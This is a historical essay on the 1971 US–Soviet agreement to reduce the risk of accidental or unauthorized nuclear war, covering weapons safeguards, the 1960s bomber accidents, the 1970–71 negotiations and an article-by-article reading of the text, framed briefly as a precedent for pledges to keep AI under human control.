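# The 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement and Pledges Against Unauthorized Nuclear Use

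## Accidental and unauthorized use, and the safeguards against it

The Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in Washington on 30 September 1971, commits each country to maintain and improve its own safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of its nuclear weapons, and to notify the other of certain incidents. It has no inspections, shared technology or common standard, so each side decides for itself what the promise requires. Whether such a promise between rivals is worth anything still matters, because the United States and China might one day promise each other, in much the same form, to keep their AI systems under human control. An answer has to start with what the two governments feared in 1971 and what they were already doing about it.

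### What the two terms cover

The agreement does not define accidental or unauthorized use (U.S. Department of State, *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*). Accidental use is an unintended nuclear launch or detonation caused by a malfunction or human error, such as a bomb going off in a plane crash or a circuit fault firing a missile. Unauthorized use is a deliberate launch or detonation by someone without the authority to order it, such as an unstable officer or a thief. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), which sets out the current American rules, defines the second category more broadly, to include the loss of a weapon or any intentional step towards arming one that the proper command has not approved.

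That definition depends on who has the authority to order nuclear use. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2020) points out that in practically every nuclear-armed state, that authority belongs to a single head of state. A reckless order from that person is therefore authorized, and safeguards against unauthorized use do not stop it.

They also do not stop a launch that follows a false alarm, when a warning system reports an attack that is not happening and a leader with full authority deliberately orders a launch. The weapons work properly and nobody disobeys. A study from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls this danger "inadvertence". The remedies for it are better warning systems and faster communication, not locks on bombs. However, an accident on one side can cause a false alarm on the other.

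### Weapons that always work and never work

A government wants a nuclear weapon to go off whenever the right person orders it and at no other time. The political scientist Peter Feaver named this the "always/never" dilemma. According to an article in War on the Rocks, deterrence makes this hard because an enemy has to believe that retaliation would follow even a surprise attack. The weapons must therefore work in the worst conditions, but political leaders also want to be sure that no accident or unauthorized person can set one off. An extra lock may jam when the weapon is needed, and a weapon kept assembled and ready may explode in a crash.

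American bombs of the late 1950s illustrate the trade-off between readiness and safety. In early models, crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and put it into the bomb only for use, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. The sealed-pit weapons that followed carried the nuclear core inside the high explosive all the time. This made them ready for instant use, but it also meant they could in principle detonate by accident, or scatter plutonium if the explosive blew up. *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), a National Security Archive collection of declassified papers, includes an August 1958 briefing in which an officer told President Eisenhower that the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation "approaches zero". Carl Carlson, a young physicist at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the arming and firing systems of American weapons, was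 apparently the main author of its 1959 safety study. He was less confident, concluding that absolute safety was impossible as long as the military needed useful weapons, and that safety was a matter of "playing percentages".

The Navy balanced control against readiness differently for different weapons. William Stevens, a retired Sandia official whose history of weapons safety the National Security Archive (2022) obtained, recalled that the Navy long insisted that nuclear weapons on ships have a removable part, which the local commander kept until the decision to fire. For submarine missiles the same arrangement was "intolerable", because it reduced readiness too much. Command arrangements involve a similar trade-off. Letting lower commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis gives a state some assurance that the weapons will be fired, but the political scientist Giles David Arceneaux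 argues that it also endangers stability. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) still addresses both sides of the problem, requiring protection against deliberate unauthorized use and against "denial of authorized use".

Every government with nuclear weapons has reasons to prevent their accidental or unauthorized use, even without a treaty. The weapons are usually on its own territory or that of its allies, so an accidental detonation would probably kill its own people or allies first. An unauthorized launch would take the decision to go to war away from the leader and might bring retaliation on a country that had not chosen to fight. Carlson argued that even officers who cared only about readiness had reason to prevent accidents, because public and diplomatic anger after one could force a "disastrous curtailment" of readiness.

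A rival's safeguards also matter, but a government has little say over them. In January 1963 Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, told a meeting of officials that the United States was spending millions of dollars to prevent an accidental launch and still could not rule one out. He thought it unlikely that the Soviets were spending as much. The meeting notes quoted in *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) record no evidence for this, and it reads like a guess. But it suggests why a mutual pledge might be useful, since each side already had reasons to control its own weapons and also had a stake in whether the other was doing the same.

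The United States was sometimes slow to fix unsafe weapons, even though fixing them was in its own interest. In 1974 a Sandia vice president, Glenn Fowler, wrote that seven types of air-delivered weapon had safety problems that called for retirement or refitting. Stevens remembered the response from the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission as "mostly delaying actions". The United States had promised Moscow three years earlier to improve its safeguards "as it deems necessary", which left plenty of room for delay. Senior officials also sidestepped questions about another weapon, a short-range missile on B-52 bombers, until Sandia's directors testified before Congress and the *Washington Post* exposed the problem. In 1990 Defense Secretary Richard Cheney then banned the missile from alert bombers in peacetime. Governments want control of their weapons, but they also weigh cost and readiness,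 and officials dislike hearing that their weapons are unsafe.

### How the safeguards work

The United States, for example, had basic standards for nuclear weapons surety long before the 1971 agreement. An official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* dated them to 1960 and said that they had not changed in substance until the latest edition.

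One safeguard is the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon. At least two screened people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong or forbidden, according to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters. The Strategic Air Command, which ran the bomber force, had a "Two-Man Policy" on its aircraft by 1959, and in October 1961 Sandia recommended a two-man rule for access to any weapon. Engineers later added a switch to bomber cockpits, away from the main arming control, so that a second crew member had to confirm the intention to release a bomb.

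Only people who pass a screening may be one of the two. Candidates go through a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of their personnel files and qualifications, and an interview. Supervisors keep evaluating those who pass and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

Permissive action links are coded locks that guard against people who get past the rules. Each is a device in or on the weapon that blocks arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Sandia developed the technology for American weapons overseas, where foreign troops were about to train with them, and American officials later disclosed it to Moscow. Crews of strategic missiles and bombers also need a code, which they receive from outside the crew once the president has authorized use.

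These barriers can have flaws. Stevens described a safety review of the Polaris A-3, a submarine missile, that found a knowledgeable crew member could tamper with the metal shields around the launch circuits and send the missile into powered flight. The Navy proposed a fix, but civilian officials judged it too weak, and the eventual changes to hardware and procedures cost millions of dollars.

Codes do not protect a warhead in an accident such as a bomber fire, so engineers rely on the warhead's design. In modern American weapons, a barrier encloses the parts that detonate the bomb and keeps out stray electricity, such as lightning or a short circuit. Electricity can pass through the barrier only by way of a switch called a stronglink, which responds to one particular pattern of long and short pulses that is very unlikely to occur naturally. There are normally two stronglinks. One needs a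 signal that a person must enter, and the other operates only after the weapon senses the motion of its proper flight path. Next to them is a weaklink, a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate and that fails early in heat or a crash. In a fire, the weaklink is supposed to fail before the stronglinks or the barrier, leaving the weapon unable to detonate.

The chemical explosive needs its own precautions. In an implosion bomb, the explosive around the core must detonate from many sides with precise timing to work as designed, but a bullet or a fall could set it off at one point. A design is one-point safe if such a detonation has no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Insensitive high explosive is harder to set off, and a fire-resistant pit contains molten plutonium for a while during a fuel fire. Not every warhead has both.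 Insensitive explosive is heavier and bulkier, and some designs have no room for it, which is another example of the always/never conflict.

The Department of Defense also requires that the chance of premature detonation in normal conditions be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime. For ten thousand weapons, the chance is at most one in 100,000. This is a design requirement that nobody can confirm by experience. When Sandia reviewed the stockpile in the mid-1970s, its experts found that for certain kinds of accident they could not predict when a nuclear detonation became likely, or even show analytically how unsafe a given weapon was. The 2024 rulebook's glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, without absolute assurance.

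### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

In the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air, ready to attack. Three of them crashed, and officials remembered the crashes.

On 24 January 1961 a wing failed on a B-52 near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of about four megatons each fell from the aircraft as it broke up. One bomb went through almost every step it would have gone through over a target. As the bomb bay twisted, it pulled out the pin that kept the bomb's generator off. The pressure switches worked, the parachute opened, the timer ran, the batteries activated, and the crush switch sent the firing signal when the bomb hit the ground. A safety switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe" and blocked the signal. The other bomb's parachute did not open and its high-voltage battery never started, but the impact turned the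 same kind of safety switch to "armed", and only damage to the contacts from the same blow left the switch useless.

Accounts differ on how many safeguards failed. Parker Jones, a government scientist who reviewed the accident in 1969, counted three out of four, according to DW's *Singularly assured destruction* (2013); Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst, said five out of six. The number depends on what one calls a safeguard, but in both accounts a single switch was the only one that held. Sandia's engineers conceded in an internal film that the bomb had worked as designed, but added that in some thirty other incidents the same kind of switch had moved to the armed position by mistake.

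On 17 January 1966, a B-52 carrying four nuclear bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Palomares, Spain, killing seven of the eleven men aboard the two aircraft. Searchers found one bomb intact on land but did not find another, which had fallen into the sea, until April. The high explosive in the other two detonated when they hit the ground and spread plutonium over the fields, but the bombs' safeguards prevented a nuclear explosion. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation.

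It held again two years later, on 21 January 1968, when a B-52 with a fire on board crashed on the sea ice near Thule, in Greenland, and all four of its bombs burned. The clean-up took four months. Denmark, which owns Greenland and prohibited nuclear weapons there, protested strongly. Within days McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off the bombers on airborne alert, and the flights ended that year. The Pentagon's summary, reprinted in the Center for Defense Information's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Accidents* (1981), lists Palomares and Thule among the reasons, along with the cost of the flights and the arrival of long-range missiles that could survive an attack. Washington gave up the riskiest practice of the decade without a Soviet promise, but by then "always" no longer depended on the flights.

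None of the three crashes involved a disloyal crew or any action by the Soviet Union. Officials worried most that an accidental detonation could set off a nuclear exchange. John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, said in 1962 that he hoped both sides had the means to prevent this, but that nobody could be certain they did.

### The hotline and the diplomacy of accidents

Until 1963 the US and Soviet leaders had no direct line to each other. Moscow proposed safeguards against surprise attack as early as 1954 and also expressed concern about accidental war. A conference of experts met in Geneva in 1958 but ended without a result. By 1962 both governments' disarmament proposals included better communication between leaders, but the Soviet Union offered it only as part of a package. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the need for better communication hard to ignore. That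 December the United States suggested treating such measures separately, and on 20 June 1963 the two countries signed a memorandum that set up the Direct Communications Link, or hotline, as the Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* recounts.

The Washington–Moscow hotline was a teletype connection, with a cable circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki and a reserve radio circuit through Tangier. Each government was responsible for the equipment on its own soil and for delivering messages promptly to its leader. The 1971 agreement applied the same division of responsibility to a much larger matter, the safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

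Diplomats class both as confidence-building measures, which make a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting its weapons. The 1971 agreement, which removed no warheads, was an executive agreement, so the president could conclude it without the two-thirds Senate vote that the American constitution requires for a treaty. It took effect on the day it was signed. It came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which opened in November 1969 to seek limits on the two countries' long-range missiles and missile defences. Accidental war began as a side subject in those talks.

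## How the agreement was negotiated, 1969–1971

Accidents were on the American agenda before the second round of SALT opened in Vienna in April 1970. The State Department's *Index* to its SALT documents shows that Gerard Smith, the head of the American delegation, had discussed accidental and unauthorized attacks with the Soviet ambassador, and that President Nixon had covered them in the delegation's instructions. By the time the two countries signed an agreement in September 1971, negotiators had removed almost everything in the Soviet proposal that would have required joint action.

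### What the Soviet delegation asked for

Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, set out his government's ideas at the end of April. Smith (1970), in *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation*, promised Nixon an American reply the following week. According to Smith's earlier telegram, which the letter's editors quote, Semenov called for "organizational and technical measures" that the two countries would take jointly and individually to guard against accidental and unauthorized launches. He also wanted them to agree on what to do if such a launch happened, and on ways to keep a provocative attack from starting a war.

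In the talks, a provocative attack meant a nuclear strike by a third country intended to draw the superpowers into war. For example, if a missile of unknown origin destroyed an American city, Washington might assume that Moscow had fired it and retaliate. Smith named no third country in his summary of the statement, but Britain and France were American allies, which left China as the obvious candidate. China had tested its first atomic bomb in 1964, fought Soviet troops on their border in 1969, and launched its first satellite the month Semenov spoke.

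Semenov's only concrete example was a geographic limit on patrols by ballistic missile submarines. He may have been thinking of missiles of unknown origin, since a missile that rises out of the sea does not show whose submarine fired it, and a launch close to the coast leaves little time to find out. The limit would also have restricted weapons. American submarines had to patrol within a few thousand kilometres of Soviet territory for their missiles to reach it, so keeping them farther away would have weakened the American deterrent. The agreement contains no such limit.

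American troops entered Cambodia at the end of April, which could easily have stopped the talks. On 4 May a Soviet adviser, Georgy Arbatov, warned Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that Moscow might have to break off SALT if the bombing continued. Moscow did not break off the talks. Smith called the official Soviet reaction "the minimum one could expect" and took it as a sign of serious interest in an arrangement.

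### Why the Americans avoided joint systems

Smith's delegation sent Washington a draft of the American reply on 8 May, and on 11 May Washington told it to change the text. According to Lambert (1973), in *The Launch on Warning Question in the First Phase of SALT*, an internal history from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the change was meant to avoid any implication that the two countries might set up joint systems against accidental or unauthorized launch. Smith gave the reply on 12 May.

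Lambert did not explain why Washington was so careful about this. Secrecy was probably one reason, because a joint system would have shown Soviet officers how American weapons and command posts worked, and perhaps where they were weak. But American officials later told Moscow about the coded locks on their weapons, so they were willing to share some information about safeguards. Politics may have mattered more. Semenov had asked for joint measures in the same statement as steps against provocative attack, so a hint of American interest in joint measures could have sounded like interest in those steps too. Two months later Kissinger raised political concerns about the "cooperative arrangements" in the Soviet proposals, which fits this explanation.

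Whatever the reason, the decision shaped the rest of the negotiation. The final agreement kept Semenov's phrase "organizational and technical" but dropped "jointly", leaving each country responsible for its own weapons.

### The argument over launch on warning

In the same statement of 12 May, Smith asked about launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has exploded. Semenov had raised the subject himself on 27 April, possibly without meaning to. During an argument about missiles with multiple warheads, he had said that early-warning systems were improving and that an enemy who attacked missile silos might find them empty, with the missiles already in flight.

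Smith asked whether this meant that a government should launch its missiles based only on a "possibly fallible reading" of its warning signals. He said that such a policy seemed inconsistent with real concern about accidental or unauthorized launch. He added that the United States wanted missiles that could survive an attack partly to avoid having to rely on such a policy.

General Nikolai Ogarkov, a senior officer in the Soviet delegation, advised Semenov not to answer immediately. He later complained in private to General Royal Allison, his American counterpart, that the Americans should not have raised the subject, because Allison, as a military man, must know the answer. Allison said he did not. Ogarkov then claimed the Soviets had taken their training doctrine from American manuals.

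The American delegation began to suspect that the Soviets mistakenly believed the United States planned to launch on warning. It reported to Washington that Soviet uncertainty might have some deterrent value but could also be dangerous. The delegation also saw some bargaining leverage in pointing out that an unlimited arms race might push a country towards launch on warning. On balance, it preferred to reassure the Soviets.

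Semenov replied on 15 May that his remark had nothing to do with accidental, unauthorized or provocative launches. He also cited Melvin Laird, the American defence secretary, who had told a Senate subcommittee three days earlier that people had suggested launch on warning the year before. Semenov took this to mean that the administration had considered it. Smith answered on 19 May that the suggestions had come from private individuals and members of Congress. He quoted Laird's opinion that the strategy was "very dangerous" and said that he would welcome a similar Soviet statement. Semenov thanked him for the clarification. Another Soviet delegate later told the Americans that his side considered the question closed, and Lambert recorded no Soviet statement like Laird's.

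The exchange may have cleared up a misunderstanding, but neither side made a promise. It also left a large gap in the agreement the delegations were negotiating, because a launch that a leader orders in response to a false alarm is neither accidental nor unauthorized. Semenov insisted on keeping the two subjects separate, and Smith, who had first connected them, did not pursue the matter.

### The note at the concert

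That summer, at a concert, Semenov handed Smith a note about provocative attack. Kissinger raised the note with Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, on 9 July 1970. According to Kissinger's own account, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of that date, Kissinger, who had written a book on the Congress of Vienna, began by congratulating Semenov on having learned some of its tactics. He then said the note seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance", in which Washington and Moscow would unite against any country that committed a provocative act.

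Neither man mentions China in this part of Kissinger's account of the conversation, but both probably had it in mind. A month earlier Kissinger had reported to Nixon that the Soviets would define a limited agreement as one that restricted missile defences to stopping attacks by third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*. His comment was about missile defence, not accidents, but it shows that he readily took "third country" to mean China. The department's editors later indexed "provocative attacks" under China too.

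Kissinger told Dobrynin that the accidental war problem had a technical side and a political side. The Americans were studying the technical means of notification, which he did not expect to cause any "undue problem". Politically, he said, some of the cooperation the Soviets were suggesting would significantly change the international order that had developed since the Second World War.

Dobrynin quickly played down the note. He said that the delegation in Vienna had written the text and that he had had doubts about it himself, fearing that people would read too much into it. The clause would not hold up an agreement, he said, if the Americans wanted it left out. Yet he also said that the major political fact for his government was an agreement on provocative attack, whatever the individual clauses. These remarks are hard to reconcile. He may have meant that Moscow wanted the Americans to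 sign something on the subject and did not much care about the wording. He may also have been conceding a clause that he already expected to lose.

Kissinger did not reject the idea of a clause on provocative attack outright either. Later in the same meeting he told Dobrynin that Nixon had read the note very carefully, considered its political side the most significant, and thought the matter important enough to be handled at a higher level than SALT. Kissinger then used this to renew his earlier proposal for a summit between the two countries' leaders. The clause later disappeared from the negotiation.

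The Soviet government wanted to sign some agreement that summer. In a note that Kissinger and Dobrynin discussed on 7 July, it offered to reach agreement in Vienna on missile defences and on accidental or "unsanctioned" use of nuclear weapons, and to leave offensive missiles for later. Dobrynin said that Semenov had instructions to concentrate on accidental and provocative attack for a while to give the Americans time to develop their position on the rest, so the subject served partly to keep the delegations busy.

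Kissinger turned the offer down two days later. Nixon had decided that limits on missile defences had to accompany limits on offensive missiles, because limiting defences alone would leave American missiles exposed to a Soviet first strike. Dobrynin asked why they should not agree on the partial accord. Kissinger repeated that this was impossible, although the United States was prepared in principle to discuss accidental war. The measures against accidents therefore had to wait, even though neither man had named any technical difficulty with them.

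### Two working groups and a finished draft

The SALT delegations handed the drafting to two special working groups, according to the U.S. Department of State. One worked on how the two governments would exchange information after a nuclear incident, and the other on improving the Washington–Moscow hotline. Both tasks were in what Kissinger had called the technical part of the subject. By the summer of 1971 the groups had settled the main points, and the delegations referred two draft agreements to their governments.

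The Americans also had to consider their allies. The State Department's editors indexed a July 1970 memorandum to Kissinger under both accidental attacks and allied interests, so his staff were considering the two together around the time of Semenov's note. Several NATO countries hosted American nuclear weapons, and a Soviet–American arrangement against third countries could have looked to them like the beginning of joint rule by the superpowers. Britain and France were third countries with nuclear weapons. A text in which each superpower promised to control its own weapons gave all these allies much less to object to. Congress was less of an obstacle, since Nixon could conclude the agreement without a Senate vote.

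### The decision to sign separately

On 15 July 1971 Nixon announced that he would visit Beijing. Four days later Kissinger met Dobrynin to find out how Moscow had taken the news. Kissinger wrote in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* of 19 July 1971 that, for the first time in his experience, Dobrynin was "totally insecure". Dobrynin wanted to know whether Nixon would still visit Moscow, and whether he might do so before going to Beijing.

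Kissinger would not change the order of the visits, but he had smaller things to offer. The United States might let American companies supply a foundry, worth up to $175 million, for a Soviet industrial project on the Kama River. It was also prepared to conclude what he called the accidental war treaty separately from the rest of SALT, "in order to mark some progress on our relationship".

A year earlier he had refused to sign anything piecemeal. But on 20 May 1971 the two governments had announced that they would negotiate limits on missile defences together with some limits on offensive missiles. This secured the link Nixon had insisted on, so there was less to gain from holding back an agreement on accidents. The announcement about Beijing also gave Washington a new reason to show Moscow that US–Soviet relations were still moving forward.

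Kissinger asked again by telephone at the end of July. In the State Department's *Transcript of a Telephone Conversation*, Dobrynin seemed puzzled and asked what exactly Kissinger had in mind. Kissinger explained that the question was whether to make the agreement separate or part of the general one. If Moscow wanted it separate, he would instruct the American delegation, then in Helsinki. Dobrynin answered that Semenov's instructions had treated the two as separate issues since Vienna. If he was right, Moscow had been willing for about a year to sign a separate agreement, and Washington had wanted to wait.

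They also talked about where to sign. Kissinger mentioned a standing invitation for Semenov to come to Washington but said he was open to other places and did not want to propose anything embarrassing. Dobrynin complained that a member of the American delegation in Helsinki had twice referred to his private talks with Kissinger, and Kissinger promised to stop it immediately. The delegations negotiated the text, while Kissinger and Dobrynin privately discussed when to conclude it.

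In August the two governments decided to go ahead with the agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT. The Soviet leaders agreed to a summit at about the same time. Dobrynin gave Kissinger their confirmation on 10 August, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Between Beijing and Moscow*, and the next day Nixon and his advisers were choosing dates for trips to China in February and Moscow in May.

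Kissinger then tried to reassure the Chinese. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, he told Nixon that he had met Huang Chen, the Chinese ambassador in Paris, on 16 August and described the main provisions of the agreement. He had stressed that the Americans "had kept out all references to third countries", and had offered to sign a similar agreement with Beijing. This is the best evidence that the Americans understood the Soviet clause as aimed at China, since otherwise Kissinger would have had little reason to tell Huang it was gone. Reassurance was also useful at that moment because China had just rejected a Soviet proposal for a conference of the five nuclear powers, and Kissinger thought that a cool American reply to the same proposal had helped to make Huang friendlier.

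The United States could make the offer to Beijing only because the negotiators had taken out the pact against provocative third countries, a version of which it could hardly have offered China. A government can promise several rivals at once to control its own weapons, because the promise is not directed against any of them. China never signed such an agreement with the United States, but the preamble to the Soviet–American one contains a similar reassurance that it is "in no way contrary to the interests of any other country".

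William Rogers, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, signed the agreement in Washington on 30 September 1971, along with the hotline agreement. Gromyko was there on a longer visit. The State Department's *Index* to its volume on Soviet relations lists both agreements among the subjects of his conversation with Nixon. Twelve days after the signing, Nixon announced that he would go to Moscow. *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XIV* records that Kissinger, explaining the decision at the time, cited accidental war as one of the areas of progress that justified a summit.

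### Fear of accidents or an easy success

The United States and the Soviet Union may have negotiated the agreement because both feared an accidental nuclear war. Another possible explanation is that they needed an early success for détente, the easing of relations between them, and chose the subject that required the fewest concessions.

Several facts support the first reading. The Soviets had raised the danger of accidental war as early as 1954, long before détente, and the US delegation already had instructions on it when Semenov made his proposal. Smith's questions about launch on warning irritated the Soviet generals and won no concession. If he had wanted only a symbolic agreement, he would probably have let Semenov's remark pass. The Soviets also signed after losing the clause on provocative attack, which Dobrynin had called the main political point. They must have seen some other value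 in the agreement, although this could have been better relations with Washington as easily as protection against accidents.

The timing supports the second reading. In July 1970 Kissinger expected no great difficulty over notification, yet he did not offer a separate agreement until a year later, four days after the news about Beijing. He would probably not have let a simple precaution wait for a bargain over missile numbers if he had thought an accident likely in the coming months. When he did make the offer, he gave the relationship with Moscow as his reason, and he made another offer, about a foundry, in the same conversation. But some of the delay was not tactical, because the working groups needed time to draft the two agreements and referred their texts to the governments only in the summer of 1971. Politics may have held up the signing by much less than a year.

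The agreement's modest demands are weaker evidence of the two governments' motives than they seem. Semenov's proposals for joint measures, limits on submarine patrols and common action against third countries would each have required the United States to sacrifice secrets, military freedom or its new relationship with China. Without them, each side promised little more than to keep doing what it already had reasons to do, and to tell the other when something went wrong. Governments looking for a quick success would have accepted those terms, but so would governments that sincerely feared accidents and trusted each other too little to work together on preventing them.

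Both motives were probably real. Concern about accidents put the subject on the agenda and accounts for most of the text. Détente, and the opening to China in particular, explains why the two governments signed in September 1971 rather than waiting for the main SALT agreements of May 1972. Neither motive was strong enough to make the United States accept a joint system or the Soviet Union hold out for one.

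## What the agreement requires, article by article

The agreement that Rogers and Gromyko signed has a short preamble and nine articles. According to the U.S. Department of State's introduction to the published text, the agreement addresses the risk that, despite elaborate precautions, a malfunction, a human failure, a misinterpreted incident or an unauthorized action could conceivably start a nuclear war. The preamble imposes no duties, but it recognizes "the need to exert every effort to avert the risk" of such a war, which matters for interpreting a later article that can be read in two ways.

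### Article 1: each side's own safeguards

Article 1 commits each party "to maintain and to improve, as it deems necessary" its existing arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use of the nuclear weapons under its control. This is a narrow promise, since each party decides which improvements are necessary, and the article covers only arrangements it already has and weapons it controls.

The phrase "as it deems necessary" makes Article 1 a self-judging clause, meaning that each party decides for itself what the duty requires. If the negotiators had written "as necessary", Moscow could have argued that a certain lock was necessary and that Washington had failed to fit it. Under the actual wording, Washington decides what is necessary for its own weapons. The US Navy considered a removable safety part "intolerable" on submarine missiles, and under Article 1 that opinion settles the matter.

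The commas leave some doubt about whether "as it deems necessary" qualifies only "improve" or "maintain" as well. If it qualifies only "improve", the duty to maintain is unconditional, and neither side may fall below the protection it had in September 1971. If it qualifies both verbs, a party may also drop a safeguard that it no longer thinks it needs. The first reading is more attractive, because otherwise "maintain" adds very little. But that reading makes sense only as a promise about the overall level of protection, since a duty to keep each old device in place would stop a government from replacing a padlock with a coded switch.

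Outsiders could not measure the level of safeguards that Article 1 required, because it refers to "existing" arrangements and the negotiators attached no list of them. A country that started with weak safeguards therefore took on only a limited obligation. If McNamara was right to suspect in 1963 that the Soviets were spending less than the Americans on preventing an accidental launch, Article 1 allowed them to keep doing so.

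The arrangements have to "guard against" accidental or unauthorized use, which obliges each party to try to prevent it, so an accidental detonation does not by itself put the weapon's owner in breach. The words "under its control" exclude British and French weapons but include American weapons on allied bases as long as American officers keep control of them. A stolen weapon is a harder case because it is arguably no longer under its owner's control when it is most dangerous. Article 2 avoids this problem by placing its duty on "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved".

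The one broad phrase is "organizational and technical", which covers both rules for people, such as screening and the two-person rule, and devices such as locks.

Article 1 still imposes a modest duty. Each government must have safeguards, form an honest opinion about whether they are good enough, and act on that opinion. It may not scrap them on a whim. It is less clear whose opinion counts. In 1974 Glenn Fowler of Sandia deemed improvements necessary, but his government did not, and its delays were probably consistent with the article.

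### Articles 2 and 3: incidents that a party must report

Article 2 requires each side to promptly notify the other of any incident that is accidental, unauthorized or otherwise unexplained, involves "a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon", and could create a risk of nuclear war. A "possible detonation" could be one that may already have happened, as when a satellite records a flash, or one that may still happen, as when a damaged bomb is lying in a field. The article does not specify whether it is enough for the chemical explosive to go off without a nuclear yield, as happened at Palomares.

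The parties promise to notify "each other", so the duty falls on both, not only on the owner of the weapon. If American sensors detected an unexplained explosion at a Soviet base, and the incident could lead to war, the United States would have to notify the Soviet Union.

The weapon's owner must also "immediately make every effort" to render it harmless or destroy it before it causes damage. No other part of the agreement requires a government to do something to a weapon. The duty applies to "such an incident", so it depends on the same conditions as the duty to notify. Strictly, an accident that could not lead to war does not trigger it, although any government would presumably try to make its own bomb safe anyway.

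Article 3 requires the parties to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with these systems or the communications that serve them. Again, this applies only if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war, here specifically "between the two countries". The two governments later read the same limit into Article 2, which lacks those words and might otherwise seem to cover an accident that could start a war with a third country. In a 1976 protocol to speed up the notices, they described both kinds of incident in terms of war between the United States and the Soviet Union. A copy of the protocol accompanies the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977).

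The agreement's wording suggests that whether an incident "could create" a risk of nuclear war is a question of fact, on which one party can tell the other that it was wrong. Other articles explicitly give each party discretion. A party improves its safeguards "as it deems necessary" under Article 1, offers information when warranted "in its view" under Article 5, and chooses channels for less urgent messages at its own discretion under Article 6. Articles 2, 3 and 4 contain no such words. The 1976 protocol follows the same pattern, using "could create" for incidents under Articles 2 and 3 and what a party "deems" warranted for the optional messages.

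In practice the difference is smaller, because the government that has the facts decides first. If it decides there was no risk, the other government may never learn there was anything to dispute.

### Articles 4 and 5: missile launches and other unexplained incidents

Article 4 requires advance notice of any planned missile launch that will go beyond the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. The requirement applies whether or not the launch risks war, because the article is about routine tests. A Soviet test that crosses Siberia and lands on Soviet soil needs no notice, and neither does an American missile fired out to sea away from the Soviet Union. The article doesn't specify how far in advance notice must be given. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, the two countries did not agree on a minimum of 24 hours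 for long-range missiles until 1988.

This is probably the easiest article to check, because each country was already watching for the other's missiles and could compare the launches it saw with the notices it received.

Article 5 covers "other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents." Each party must act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misinterpreting its actions. It *may* also inform the other party, or ask it for information, when it thinks the interest in avoiding nuclear war warrants this. The 1971 text does not require the other party to answer such a request.

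The 1976 protocol partly fills that gap. A party that receives a request for clarification in one of the agreed emergency situations must urgently send "appropriate information at its disposal". If it has received only a notice, it replies "as it deems necessary". The protocol also lets the launching country judge, when a test missile without a nuclear weapon goes off course towards foreign territory, whether the other party might misunderstand the flight and whether to send a warning.

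### Articles 6 to 9: channels, consultation and duration

Under Article 6, the parties make "primary use" of the hotline for urgent messages and can send less urgent ones however they like. According to a 1977 U.S. Department of Defense description, an American message needed the president's approval, and the duty officer at the Pentagon had to confirm with the White House that the text was authentic before releasing it. Two or three sentences could reach Moscow within five minutes. Official Soviet messages took about ten minutes to translate. If translation in Moscow took as long, the Soviet leader could read a notice sent "immediately" after about 15 minutes at best.

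Article 7 provides for consultations on carrying out or amending the agreement, but only "as mutually agreed", so either side can decline. The two governments used firmer language two years later in their Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, under which they "shall immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a nuclear conflict threatens (text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, 1973).

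In December 1972 the two countries gave Article 7 a permanent forum by setting up the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that worked mainly on that year's SALT agreements but was also responsible for the 1971 agreement. Robert Buchheim, an American official, described the commission to senators in the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). By September 1979 it was holding its sixteenth session. It met in private, and neither side could publish its proceedings unless both commissioners agreed.

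Article 8 gives the agreement unlimited duration, and no article provides for withdrawal. Russia Matters listed it as still in force in January 2020. Article 9 brought the agreement into force on signature, so the administration had to consult Congress and the allies before signing. In a directive of 4 August 1971, part of the National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), Nixon authorized Smith to initial the agreement once Washington had approved the text, but postponed signature until after those consultations.

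### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement does not define "accidental", "unauthorized", "incident" or "detonation". It has no deadlines beyond "immediately" and "in advance". It also has no rule about what a notice must contain, so a government could satisfy Article 2 with one vague sentence. By contrast, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, published by the United Nations (1986), requires a state to report an accident's nature, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location.

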